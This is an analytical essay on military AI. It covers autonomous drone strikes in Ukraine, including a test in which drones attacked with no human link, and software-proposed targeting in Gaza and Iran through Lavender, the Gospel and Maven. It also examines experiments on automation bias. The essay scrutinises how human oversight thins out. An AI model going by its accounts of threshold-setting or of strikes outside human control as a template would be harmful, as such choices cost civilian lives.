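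In some tests, the software has done worse than people. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that it regularly missed tanks and other targets that pilots could see, even though it had been trained on footage of them. An enemy can also make targets harder to recognise. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases and damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, according to UNITED24 Media's *AI Arms Race*. Russian crews then repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them.

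The threshold falls as jamming gets worse, though. If jamming stops 90 of the 100 piloted drones, the pilots hit only 8 targets, and software that succeeds 9% of the time does better. An army under heavy jamming may thus have a reason to use an unreliable weapon, although this calculation leaves out anything the other 91 drones hit instead of their targets.

Commanders worry more about attacks on their own troops. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher, described in March 2025 how recognition software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not delegate such decisions. Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that every branch of the military wanted a person able to stop an attack, more for safety than for ethical reasons. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes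 machine guns that detect and track people automatically. It says it could also enable automatic fire, but it has not done so because soldiers on both sides may wear the same uniform.

The size of *c* depends heavily on where the weapon flies. Far behind enemy lines, *c* is much smaller because there are no friendly soldiers to hit, and jamming or distance often makes a link hard to keep. If this reasoning is right, armies will delegate first in attacks on the enemy's rear, which is also where most civilians are. The cases so far fit fairly well. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was attacking a city, and Ukraine has tried its own system in occupied Crimea. But there are only a few cases, and the Bakhmut test took place at the front.

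Allies can also discourage a government from loosening human control. Britain's defence ministry helps to fund Tsvok's centre, and Ukraine depends on Western partners for much else, so it has more to lose from a scandal than Russia does. It is hard to say how much this restrains Ukraine in practice, because the same partners are automating their own weapons.

None of these conditions is permanent. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, says its software identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty and expects the next version to match the best pilots. Hipp is predicting the performance of a product he sells, and the 80% figure describes the software's confidence, not how often it is right. But if his forecast comes true, *a* will rise and *c* will fall, and an army that kept people in the loop only because it distrusted the software will no longer have a reason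 to. Civilians in the search area affect the result only to the extent that one of the armies wants to avoid killing them.

### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported the ten-drone attack near Bakhmut, which had taken place as a test two years earlier. The crew had switched the quadcopters to what the maker called "Terminator mode".

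Kokhanovskyy described the mission at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Once the drones were flying, nobody could stop them or watch what they did. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video." The Ukrainians later sent piloted drones to look at the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Later accounts that report two dead, or "at least two", seem to take the figure from that remark.

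The evidence is much weaker than for the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose parts investigators could examine. The only source is Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous attacks. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Still, a manufacturer has little to gain from inventing such a modest result, and the drones could plausibly do this. The piloted drones could show that there were bodies and a truck, but not what the soldiers were doing when the autonomous drones struck. Because the front was under constant fire, something else could have killed them.

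It is also unclear whether the test broke any rule. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, and that officials at the press event said the government was discussing looser rules with companies. But Bondar said in March 2025, after the test, that Ukraine had no law or regulation on this, only a shared view that people should be able to intervene, so the ban may be newer than the test.

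Jamming does not fully explain the mission either. Piloted drones flew over the same area afterwards and sent back pictures, so a link was possible there at least some of the time. The crew seems to have switched off human control to find out what would happen.

One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop is militarily better. Hitting two soldiers and a truck with ten drones is an unimpressive result, but there may have been little else to hit, and nobody flew ten piloted drones over the same ground for comparison. By all accounts, Ukraine ran only one trial. It may have stopped because the results were poor, or because of the same fear of friendly fire that kept DevDroid's guns from firing automatically.

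### How common autonomy is in late 2026

Terminal guidance has spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones, of which only about 10,000, or 0.5%, are known to have had AI guidance. Breaking Defense took these figures from Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. According to Axe, short-range drones got the software on a large scale in 2025. Drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front followed in spring 2026.

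*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of these American-made weapons in the three months to September, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. This one type of weapon therefore accounted for more than 5,000 AI-guided attacks in three months, which is at least half the number of drones known to have AI guidance in Ukraine's orders for 2024.

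No reliable figure exists for the overall share. Ukraine set aside about 30 billion euros for 9 million drones in 2026, and Hornets at that rate would make up only about 0.4% of them. Most of the 9 million are probably cheap short-range drones, and how many have terminal guidance is unknown.

The Hornet is also hard to classify. Janes, the defence publisher, describes a system for autonomously detecting, tracking and engaging targets, but neither that description nor the source's phrase "guidance and targeting" makes clear whether the crew or the software chooses each target. If crews mark each target before the software takes over, this is terminal guidance. If they send the Hornet to a road and let it pick a lorry, Ukraine has used thousands of autonomous weapons. A Russian security source told the news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones now fly to their targets on pre-programmed routes,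 but a drone that flies itself to fixed coordinates does not choose its target.

Weapons that clearly choose their own targets still seem to be uncommon. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine learning generally needed an operator to identify the target. More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that full autonomy was not in wide use, though Walrus said both sides already had the capability and expected more of it within 18 months. AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (November 2026) says such weapons are "not yet in widespread use". Fedorov said in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that the drone Ukraine had tried in Crimea was not in mass production.

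Russia may have moved beyond experimenting with autonomous drones. In July, Beskrestnov warned of mass use of the autonomous Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, although he gave no number. On 2 December, drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv, according to a later issue of Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but the report does not establish that the drones over Kyiv did so.

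Cost will not hold either side back for long. The Russian systems run on small computers that cost about $100, while Ukraine's budget works out at roughly 3,300 euros a drone. Capable autonomous drones will cost somewhat more, because good thermal cameras are much more expensive than the computer. A heavier processor also means the drone can carry less explosive. But a drone with terminal guidance already has a camera and a processor, so a software update may be enough to let it choose targets. That change would not appear in any count of drones bought.

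## Targets proposed by software in Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, commanders are under pressure to drop human approval. Israel and the United States have officially kept it in Gaza and Iran, where people accept or reject targets that software helps to find. The dispute there is over how much those people still decide.

Israel's best-known decision-support systems are the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures, and Lavender, which reportedly rates people. The public learned of Lavender from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli army disputes much of what they said. American forces use Maven, which began as the image-recognition software described earlier and now combines many kinds of intelligence for commanders. It runs on software from the American company Palantir.

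### From surveillance data to an air strike

The process starts with a very large database called "the pool," which holds intercepted messages, satellite images and social media material, according to The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the Israeli systems.

Software then ranks people or places. In a February 2023 lecture, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this was Lavender or a closely related tool. The tool's developers give it the records of known members of armed groups and unlabelled records of many other people. The software identifies features the known members share and scores everyone else by how closely they match. A person's score can rise if they belong to a chat group with a suspected militant or change phones often, which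 many people in a war zone do for ordinary reasons.

Officers set a threshold, and the software proposes the names that score above it. Israel's armed forces (IDF, 2024) describe a procedure in which an analyst must then examine each proposal independently. A second intelligence officer approves the target. After an assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm, an operational commander decides whether to strike.

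To strike a person, the army also has to find them. A program called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracks phones and alerts an officer when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that does this. Officers estimate how many civilians are in the building and choose a bomb. Afterwards, someone may assess the result.

At each step, a person works with something that other people have already shaped.

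| Step | What the person sees | What others have settled |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A name and a score | Whose records trained the software |
| Proposal | Names above a threshold | How high the threshold is |
| Review | The name and any evidence there is time to open | How many sources to check |
| Civilian estimate | A number or a coloured light | How to count people, and how many may die |
| Decision to strike | A target and an estimate | Whether to mention that software found the target |
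| Assessment | Damage to the target | Whether anyone counts the dead civilians |

A reviewer cannot easily spot a mistake in the training records. A source who worked with Lavender's developers told +972 that the training data included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives". The software would give high scores to people who communicate like civil defence workers, and those scores would look like any others to the reviewer.

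Senior commanders may know even less. According to the Washington Post, an analyst could open the evidence behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not distinguish the software's findings from those of human sources. A commander who wanted to be more careful with the software's findings could not tell which ones they were.

### One threshold and thousands of names

Suppose, with invented figures, that software scores 30,000 members of armed groups and a million civilians. A high threshold flags half the members and one civilian in 1,000. A lower one flags 80% of the members and one civilian in 100.

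| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Members on the list | 15,000 | 24,000 |
| Civilians on the list | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total names | 16,000 | 34,000 |
| Share of names that are wrong | 6% | 29% |

The lower threshold adds 18,000 names, half of them civilians. An officer who had learned to trust the first list would have good reason to distrust every new name on the second, but the software presents old and new names the same way.

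This makes the best-known figure about Lavender hard to interpret. According to +972, the army checked several hundred of its names by hand, found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and about two weeks into the war allowed officers to adopt its lists without checking each name. At its peak the list had 37,000 names. If the 90% held for all of them, about 3,700 were not affiliated with Hamas. The sample was large enough, since even 300 names would give a margin of error of three or four percentage points. But the result applies only to the threshold in use when the army took the sample, and officers changed that threshold. One officer, whom +972 calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". B. also said that under a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the software began proposing police officers and civil defence staff as targets.

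Lowering a threshold is a human decision, but it covers thousands of people at once. The campaign group Article 36 feared this when it asked for control "over individual attacks". Senior commanders did not always make such decisions. Another of +972's sources described adding about 1,200 names to a tracking system without orders, because the number of attacks had fallen. The source later thought this had been a serious decision to make at that level.

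### The dispute over Lavender

+972's sources said that for junior militants, the only check before a bombing was whether the target was male, since the armed groups have no women. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a civilian man, such as one carrying a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and claimed to have had "zero added value as a human". At that speed, one officer working without a break could approve all 37,000 names in under nine days.

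The army denies this. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says it is not a list of people eligible for attack. It also rejects any claim that it has a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a longer account, which it last updated in October 2026, the army adds that neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

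The army's claim that it does not use an AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist is hard to accept, because the Unit 8200 officer's lecture described one. According to +972, which obtained a recording, the officer said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." The officer also said that people make the final decisions, which agrees with the army's account.

The rest of the denial mostly describes what the procedures require, while the sources describe what some units did, so both can be accurate. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that checking varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed that someone was a militant only after overhearing the person talk about belonging to Hamas's military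 wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The army replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. The Washington Post investigation they cite supports only part of this. It reports that reviews took between three minutes and five hours. But it also reports that the army cut the number of human sources required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one at the start of the war, and that some soldiers attacked people without any confirmation. One person familiar with the process said that halving the work was acceptable in a war, but that "they sometimes cut all the work".

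The commanders' thresholds and the 20-second checks can both be part of the explanation. If commanders accept a 10% error rate, a subordinate has little reason to spend an hour looking for errors. Another of +972's sources said mistakes "were treated statistically".

It is much less clear how long this went on. +972 dates the blanket approval to about two weeks into the war, but one of its sources, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. If both are right, the two periods barely overlapped. Another source said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the army put everyone Lavender had marked into its tracking systems. The 37,000 figure is a count of names, and nobody has published how many of those people the army attacked.

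### Permitted deaths and estimated residents

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack that killed about 1,200 people, Israel's military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even against the lowest-ranking fighters. According to Kingsley, officers in earlier wars in Gaza approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit for other strikes was sometimes five and rarely ten or more. A second order the next day allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and the leadership removed that cap two days later.

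An officer could still refuse a strike that fell within the limit. The army says it weighs advantage against harm for each strike and never by category. But +972's sources said officers applied the limit to all suspected junior militants without weighing each case. If so, the order had already set how many civilian deaths one low-ranking fighter could justify, which is the hardest judgment in the review.

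The estimate that officers compared with the limit was often poor. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate how many residents remained in each. Officers typically assumed that a building's residents had left at the same rate as their neighbours. The Washington Post describes a version of this system that showed a green light if 25% or fewer of the residents seemed to remain, after which a commander could decide whether to bomb.

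Suppose 40 people lived in a building before the war and phone activity in the sector has fallen by 75%. The officer sees an estimate of 10 people and a green light, and the strike is well within the limit of 20. But phone activity would fall by the same amount if half the residents had stayed and half of their phones had no power, and then 20 people would be inside. If a family of eight had also taken shelter there, the number would be 28 and the officer would need permission from someone more senior, but the estimate on the screen would still be 10.

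The estimate could also be hours old. In November 2023 the air force bombed a building to kill a money changer, seven hours after officers had last checked his location. He had already left, and the strike killed two women. Eleven officers told the New York Times that the army rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. Without those counts, it could hardly find out how wrong its estimates were.

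### Minutes per target

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, and the time per target would grow in proportion to the number of reviewers.

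| Reviewers working without pause | Time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 208 | 5 hours |
| 2,000 | 48 hours |

In eight-hour shifts, an armed force needs 60 people to keep 20 at work. If two people have to check every target, the 29 minutes available for each target fall to about 14. Even so, the number of strikes does not show that the review was meaningless. American planners also knew that the war was coming and could have reviewed many of the first day's targets beforehand, so the rate of reviews probably differed from the rate of strikes.

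By the end of the first month, the total had reached 13,000. That is roughly 400 targets a day after the first day, which would give 20 reviewers about 70 minutes for each. The pace was slower than on the first day, but staff probably had to find and check many of the later targets during the fighting.

The first and last figures for larger teams correspond to a real comparison. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using Maven before 2026 needed 20 people to do the work of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both handled the same number of targets, the staff time for each target fell by 99%. Much of the time cut was presumably spent on searching and copying, which software can do without harm, but some of it was spent by people who might have noticed that a record looked wrong.

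The Israeli figures also show that an average review time reveals little about the time spent on any one target. The army announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, about 440 a day since the war began. The Washington Post reports that the target centre has about 300 soldiers, working around the clock. If a third of them were on duty at any time and all of them reviewed targets, they had more than five staff-hours for each target. Not all of them reviewed targets, and some targets came from other units. The average could be five staff-hours even if the soldiers spent days on a senior commander and 20 seconds on a junior militant, a division of time that one of +972's sources thought sensible.

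### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Kill Chain*, an essay in the newsletter Artificial Bureaucracy, says they hit it at least twice during lessons and killed 175 to 180 people, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) puts the toll at 123 schoolchildren. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

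The Pentagon has said very little about the cause. An investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them as of 20 September, according to IBTimes UK.

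The public therefore knows about the cause only through press accounts of an unreleased review. IBTimes UK reported that the review named outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven as contributing factors. The article's headline makes a stronger claim, that the Pentagon blamed the AI system. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes the basic problem as a military record that had not been updated after the site changed.

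An old record can mislead people even when they use no AI. If these accounts are right, a reviewer who checked the proposal only against that record would have approved the strike, even with five hours instead of 29 minutes. To catch the error, someone had to check another source, such as a recent satellite image. Specialists in civilian harm might have done so, which makes the reported staff cuts at least as important as the software. Maven may have made things worse by moving the record from the database to a strike order faster, with fewer people handling it, but nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether that happened here.

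Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. This could be true even if officers relied on Maven too much, because a program that correctly displays an outdated record is working as designed. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

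Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. We learn little about Minab from the first statement, because the Israeli army says the same about Gaza, where the dispute is over what the final decision consisted of. Claude's role, if any, may be hard for anyone to establish. Newcastle University (2026) reports that the US military says it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific air strikes.

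*Kill Chain* says that within days of the strike, people were publicly discussing whether Claude had selected the school. Claude was not the only model in use. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government, while defending Elon Musk's data centre in court, said it had used his AI model, Grok, to enable strikes on Iran. No public evidence shows that either model chose the school.

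### When every strike is lawful

The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that fast target production can do great harm even if every target is correct and every strike is lawful. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) points out that the law of war never obliges an army to make every attack it permits. Armies have usually attacked far fewer targets than the law allows, sometimes from moral or practical restraint and sometimes because they could not find more. Software removes the difficulty of finding more; in Shereshevsky's example, analysts who once found 100 lawful targets a year could have a system that finds 50 a day.

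At that rate the system finds 18,250 targets a year. Suppose each strike kills two civilians on average, and this is proportionate to the military gain. If the army attacks every target, civilian deaths rise from 200 to 36,500 a year. Each strike is still as lawful as before, because the legal test of proportionality applies to each attack separately.

Events in Gaza partly fit the argument. The air force used up much of its pre-war list of targets within days. Two people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that the Gospel's new targets then let the campaign continue uninterrupted. But the order permitting 20 civilian deaths came on the first afternoon, about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. The leadership had already decided to accept far more deaths, and the software helped it act on that decision on a large scale. The supply of bombs still limited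 the campaign, too. E. told +972 that the army stopped attacking junior militants mainly to save bombs.

Shereshevsky says that the argument is theoretical and that nobody yet knows whether armies in such a bitter war would cause much less destruction without the software. They might attack just as widely, but with worse information.

The best defence of these systems also rests on that possibility. The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate, and Shereshevsky accepts that AI may help armies tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. In Gaza, careful officers sometimes traced the phones of a building's known residents before a strike, which could take more than an hour. Software that did this reliably in seconds would save lives if officers called off strikes because of what it found.

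Total civilian harm depends on both the harm of each strike and the number of strikes. If better information halves the deaths per strike, total deaths fall only if the army carries out fewer than twice as many strikes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel used the tools more for speed than for accuracy. The reporting supports this, since officers under pressure for more targets often skipped the slower checks.

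Blaise Misztal, of a Washington institute that supports close military ties with Israel, offers a different defence, arguing that finding targets faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties. So far, neither war has supported this claim. The Gaza war was in its fifteenth month when the Washington Post published Misztal's remark, and fighting with Iran continued nearly nine months after its first day of 1,000 targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. But either war might have lasted longer without the software.

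Shany and Shereshevsky suggest tightening the rule on proportionality for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define and that a defender might respond by placing more fighters among civilians. A fixed number can also become an allowance. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, said mid-ranking officers could have read Israel's cap of 500 endangered civilians a day as a quota to reach. Applying the rule would also require a record of which strikes the software had helped to prepare, and the US military says it has no way of identifying them.

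## What experiments show about people who receive machine advice

Reports from Gaza and Iran describe officers approving targets that software had proposed. Outsiders rarely know which proposals were wrong, so these reports cannot show how often the officers would have noticed a wrong one. Experimenters can measure this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. Since 2022, several teams have run experiments on machine advice in military tasks. In some, people gave up right answers because a machine giving random answers disagreed with them. In others, soldiers trusted a machine less than a human analyst, or ignored it.

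### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bakery that software has labelled a weapons store. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, an officer might not look at a recent photograph because a digital map of protected sites shows no school.

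*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons why people rely too much on machines. Accepting a machine's answer saves them the effort of thinking, and sharing a decision with a machine can spare them some of the guilt if it goes wrong.

A single decision cannot show whether a reviewer has automation bias or algorithm aversion, the rejection of good machine advice. Suppose a reviewer working alone would judge 80 targets out of 100 correctly, and the software judges 90 correctly. If the reviewer cannot tell which of the software's answers are wrong, accepting them all gives 10 mistakes instead of 20. Those 10 are errors of commission, but they are not evidence of bias. A more sceptical reviewer might catch five of the 10 but reject nine good answers, making 14 mistakes in total. That is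 a higher count but perhaps not a morally worse result, because a wrong approval may kill a family, while a wrong rejection may only delay a strike.

To show bias, an experimenter therefore has to know how good the advice was, how well the person performed without it, and what the person had reason to believe about both. Most of these experiments provide only weak evidence on the last point.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

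*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They practised on five aircraft, with feedback, and then judged ten more. They had 10 seconds for each aircraft in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

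After a participant answered, a "team member" usually gave an opinion, and the participant could then change their answer. The researchers described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right, regardless of the description.

Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

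The curve is plausible but not very steep, and its high end is based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale of AI background, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer also doesn't necessarily show bias, since the advice could be right. There is some evidence that people with more background made better changes. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background increased.

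A bigger problem is that the participants were very poor at the task. With no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, when tossing a coin would have given 2.5. People who are guessing do no worse by taking someone else's guess. Horowitz and Kahn's later work also found a large difference between soldiers and the public in identifying aircraft, contrary to their argument that the public can stand in for soldiers here because there is no reason to expect one.

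### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the civilians.

The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

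| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a regression that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. Its figures are about twice as high as those in the second row, mainly because it leaves out the trials in which the advice was right. Those made up roughly half of the 516 trials, and nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. The cadets made 20 errors in the remaining 240 or so trials, a rate of around 8%. The higher figures are more useful because they measure how often people go along with the machine when it is wrong.

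Even these figures probably understate the difference between cadets and civilians, because wrong advice could mislead only participants whose first answer was right. It agreed with those whose first answer was wrong. If first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer about 11% of the time when the AI contradicted it (8.3 divided by 0.77), and civilians about 35% of the time. But many of the civilians' right answers must have been lucky guesses, which people give up easily.

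The figures for rejected advice are much less useful because they seem to include every easier trial with AI advice, although Kahn and colleagues say they counted only cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which makes about 524 trials, close to the 516 in the table. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, against 1,592 in the table. If all these trials were included, a cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer was counted as averse to algorithms. If the cadets' first answers were also as accurate as their practice answers, around 200 of their 229 "rejections" were of this kind.

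This undermines the paper's claim that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. It also means the near-identical figures of 44.4% and 45.1% do not show that cadets and civilians were equally averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their measure cannot distinguish people's distrust of the machine from confidence in their own first answer.

They suggest that the cadets followed wrong advice less often because of their training. This is possible, but the experiment did not vary training, and the cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy and had volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the civilians. The civilians had also taken the test in 2022, three years earlier, before most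 people had used an AI chatbot, though Kahn and colleagues think the average person's understanding has changed little since then. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the regression neither that knowledge nor their trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, as the Army would hope. The matched civilians made almost no distinction. But both kinds of adviser were right about half the time, so the description was worthless in this experiment, and soldiers who pay attention to test results depend on whoever ran the tests.

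The experiment did not cover errors of omission, since the adviser never stayed silent about something it should have reported.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

People deferred to machine advice most often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Its two experiments had 558 participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online. The researchers first reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemy fighters and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

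When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. These figures imply that people reversed about 53% of their right answers and about 72% of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were mistaken. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which would mean that people reversed right answers more often than wrong ones, although the paper reports the opposite.

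The robot's appearance made little difference. Even when a plain machine gave its advice in a text box, people reversed 65.1% of the answers it disputed. Their doubt about their own answers mattered more. In the laboratory, participants who changed their answers had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100 beforehand, compared with about 66 for those who didn't. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

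Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, partly because the robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and then disagreed with them half the time, which might have made them suspicious. But this was very weak evidence that its advice was random. A good robot, right 90% of the time, would disagree with a person who is right 72% of the time in about four rounds out of 12. In about a sixth of 12-round sets, it would disagree at least six times. Participants never learned which answers were right, so they could hardly have told the random robot from a good one.

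In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who believes the robot is more able should usually change their answer when it disagrees. Their mistake was believing this when they had almost no evidence for it except that the researchers had introduced the robot as a partner.

These experiments do not show how soldiers would behave. The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets.

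### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came much closer to real targeting. The researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system that an armed force had used to select targets, and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, "especially in scenarios involving high collateral damage". Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

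This experiment is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. It included far more military personnel than any other, and they come from an armed force that has used such systems in war. Shereshevsky also points out that much of the legal writing on the subject assumes automation bias without testing for it.

But the result compares two sources of advice and does not measure how often people would catch a wrong target. If officers approved 80 of 100 strikes proposed by human analysts and 70 of 100 proposed by software, they would be more sceptical of the software but could still be approving most of its mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to plant proposals with errors an officer could discover and count how many the officers approve.

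The participants also knew that researchers were studying them, which gave them a reason to decide carefully. One reader of Schneier's blog asked whether they would have behaved differently otherwise, given reports that officers approved Lavender's names in about 20 seconds. Another reader, who summarised the full paper, reported that men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, approval depends on much more than the source of the information.

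### What explanations do to approval

The second Israeli experiment added an explanation to each proposal, consisting, according to the reader's summary, of three pieces of the underlying data. According to the abstract, explanations reduced the aversion and made people evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information eliminated the gap between software and human officers.

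If armed forces explained every proposal, the effect on civilians would depend on which proposals the explanations led people to approve. In the invented example below, software proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong.

| | No explanation | Explanation that only reassures | Explanation that helps people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right targets approved, out of 90 | 54 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong targets approved, out of 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
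| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 10% | 10% | 3% |

Both kinds of explanation reduce aversion to the machine's advice. The reassuring kind raises approvals from 60 to 80 and leads to two more wrong strikes, while the useful kind raises approvals to 74 and leads to four fewer. A study that measures only how often people approve therefore cannot show whether an explanation leads to more wrong strikes or fewer.

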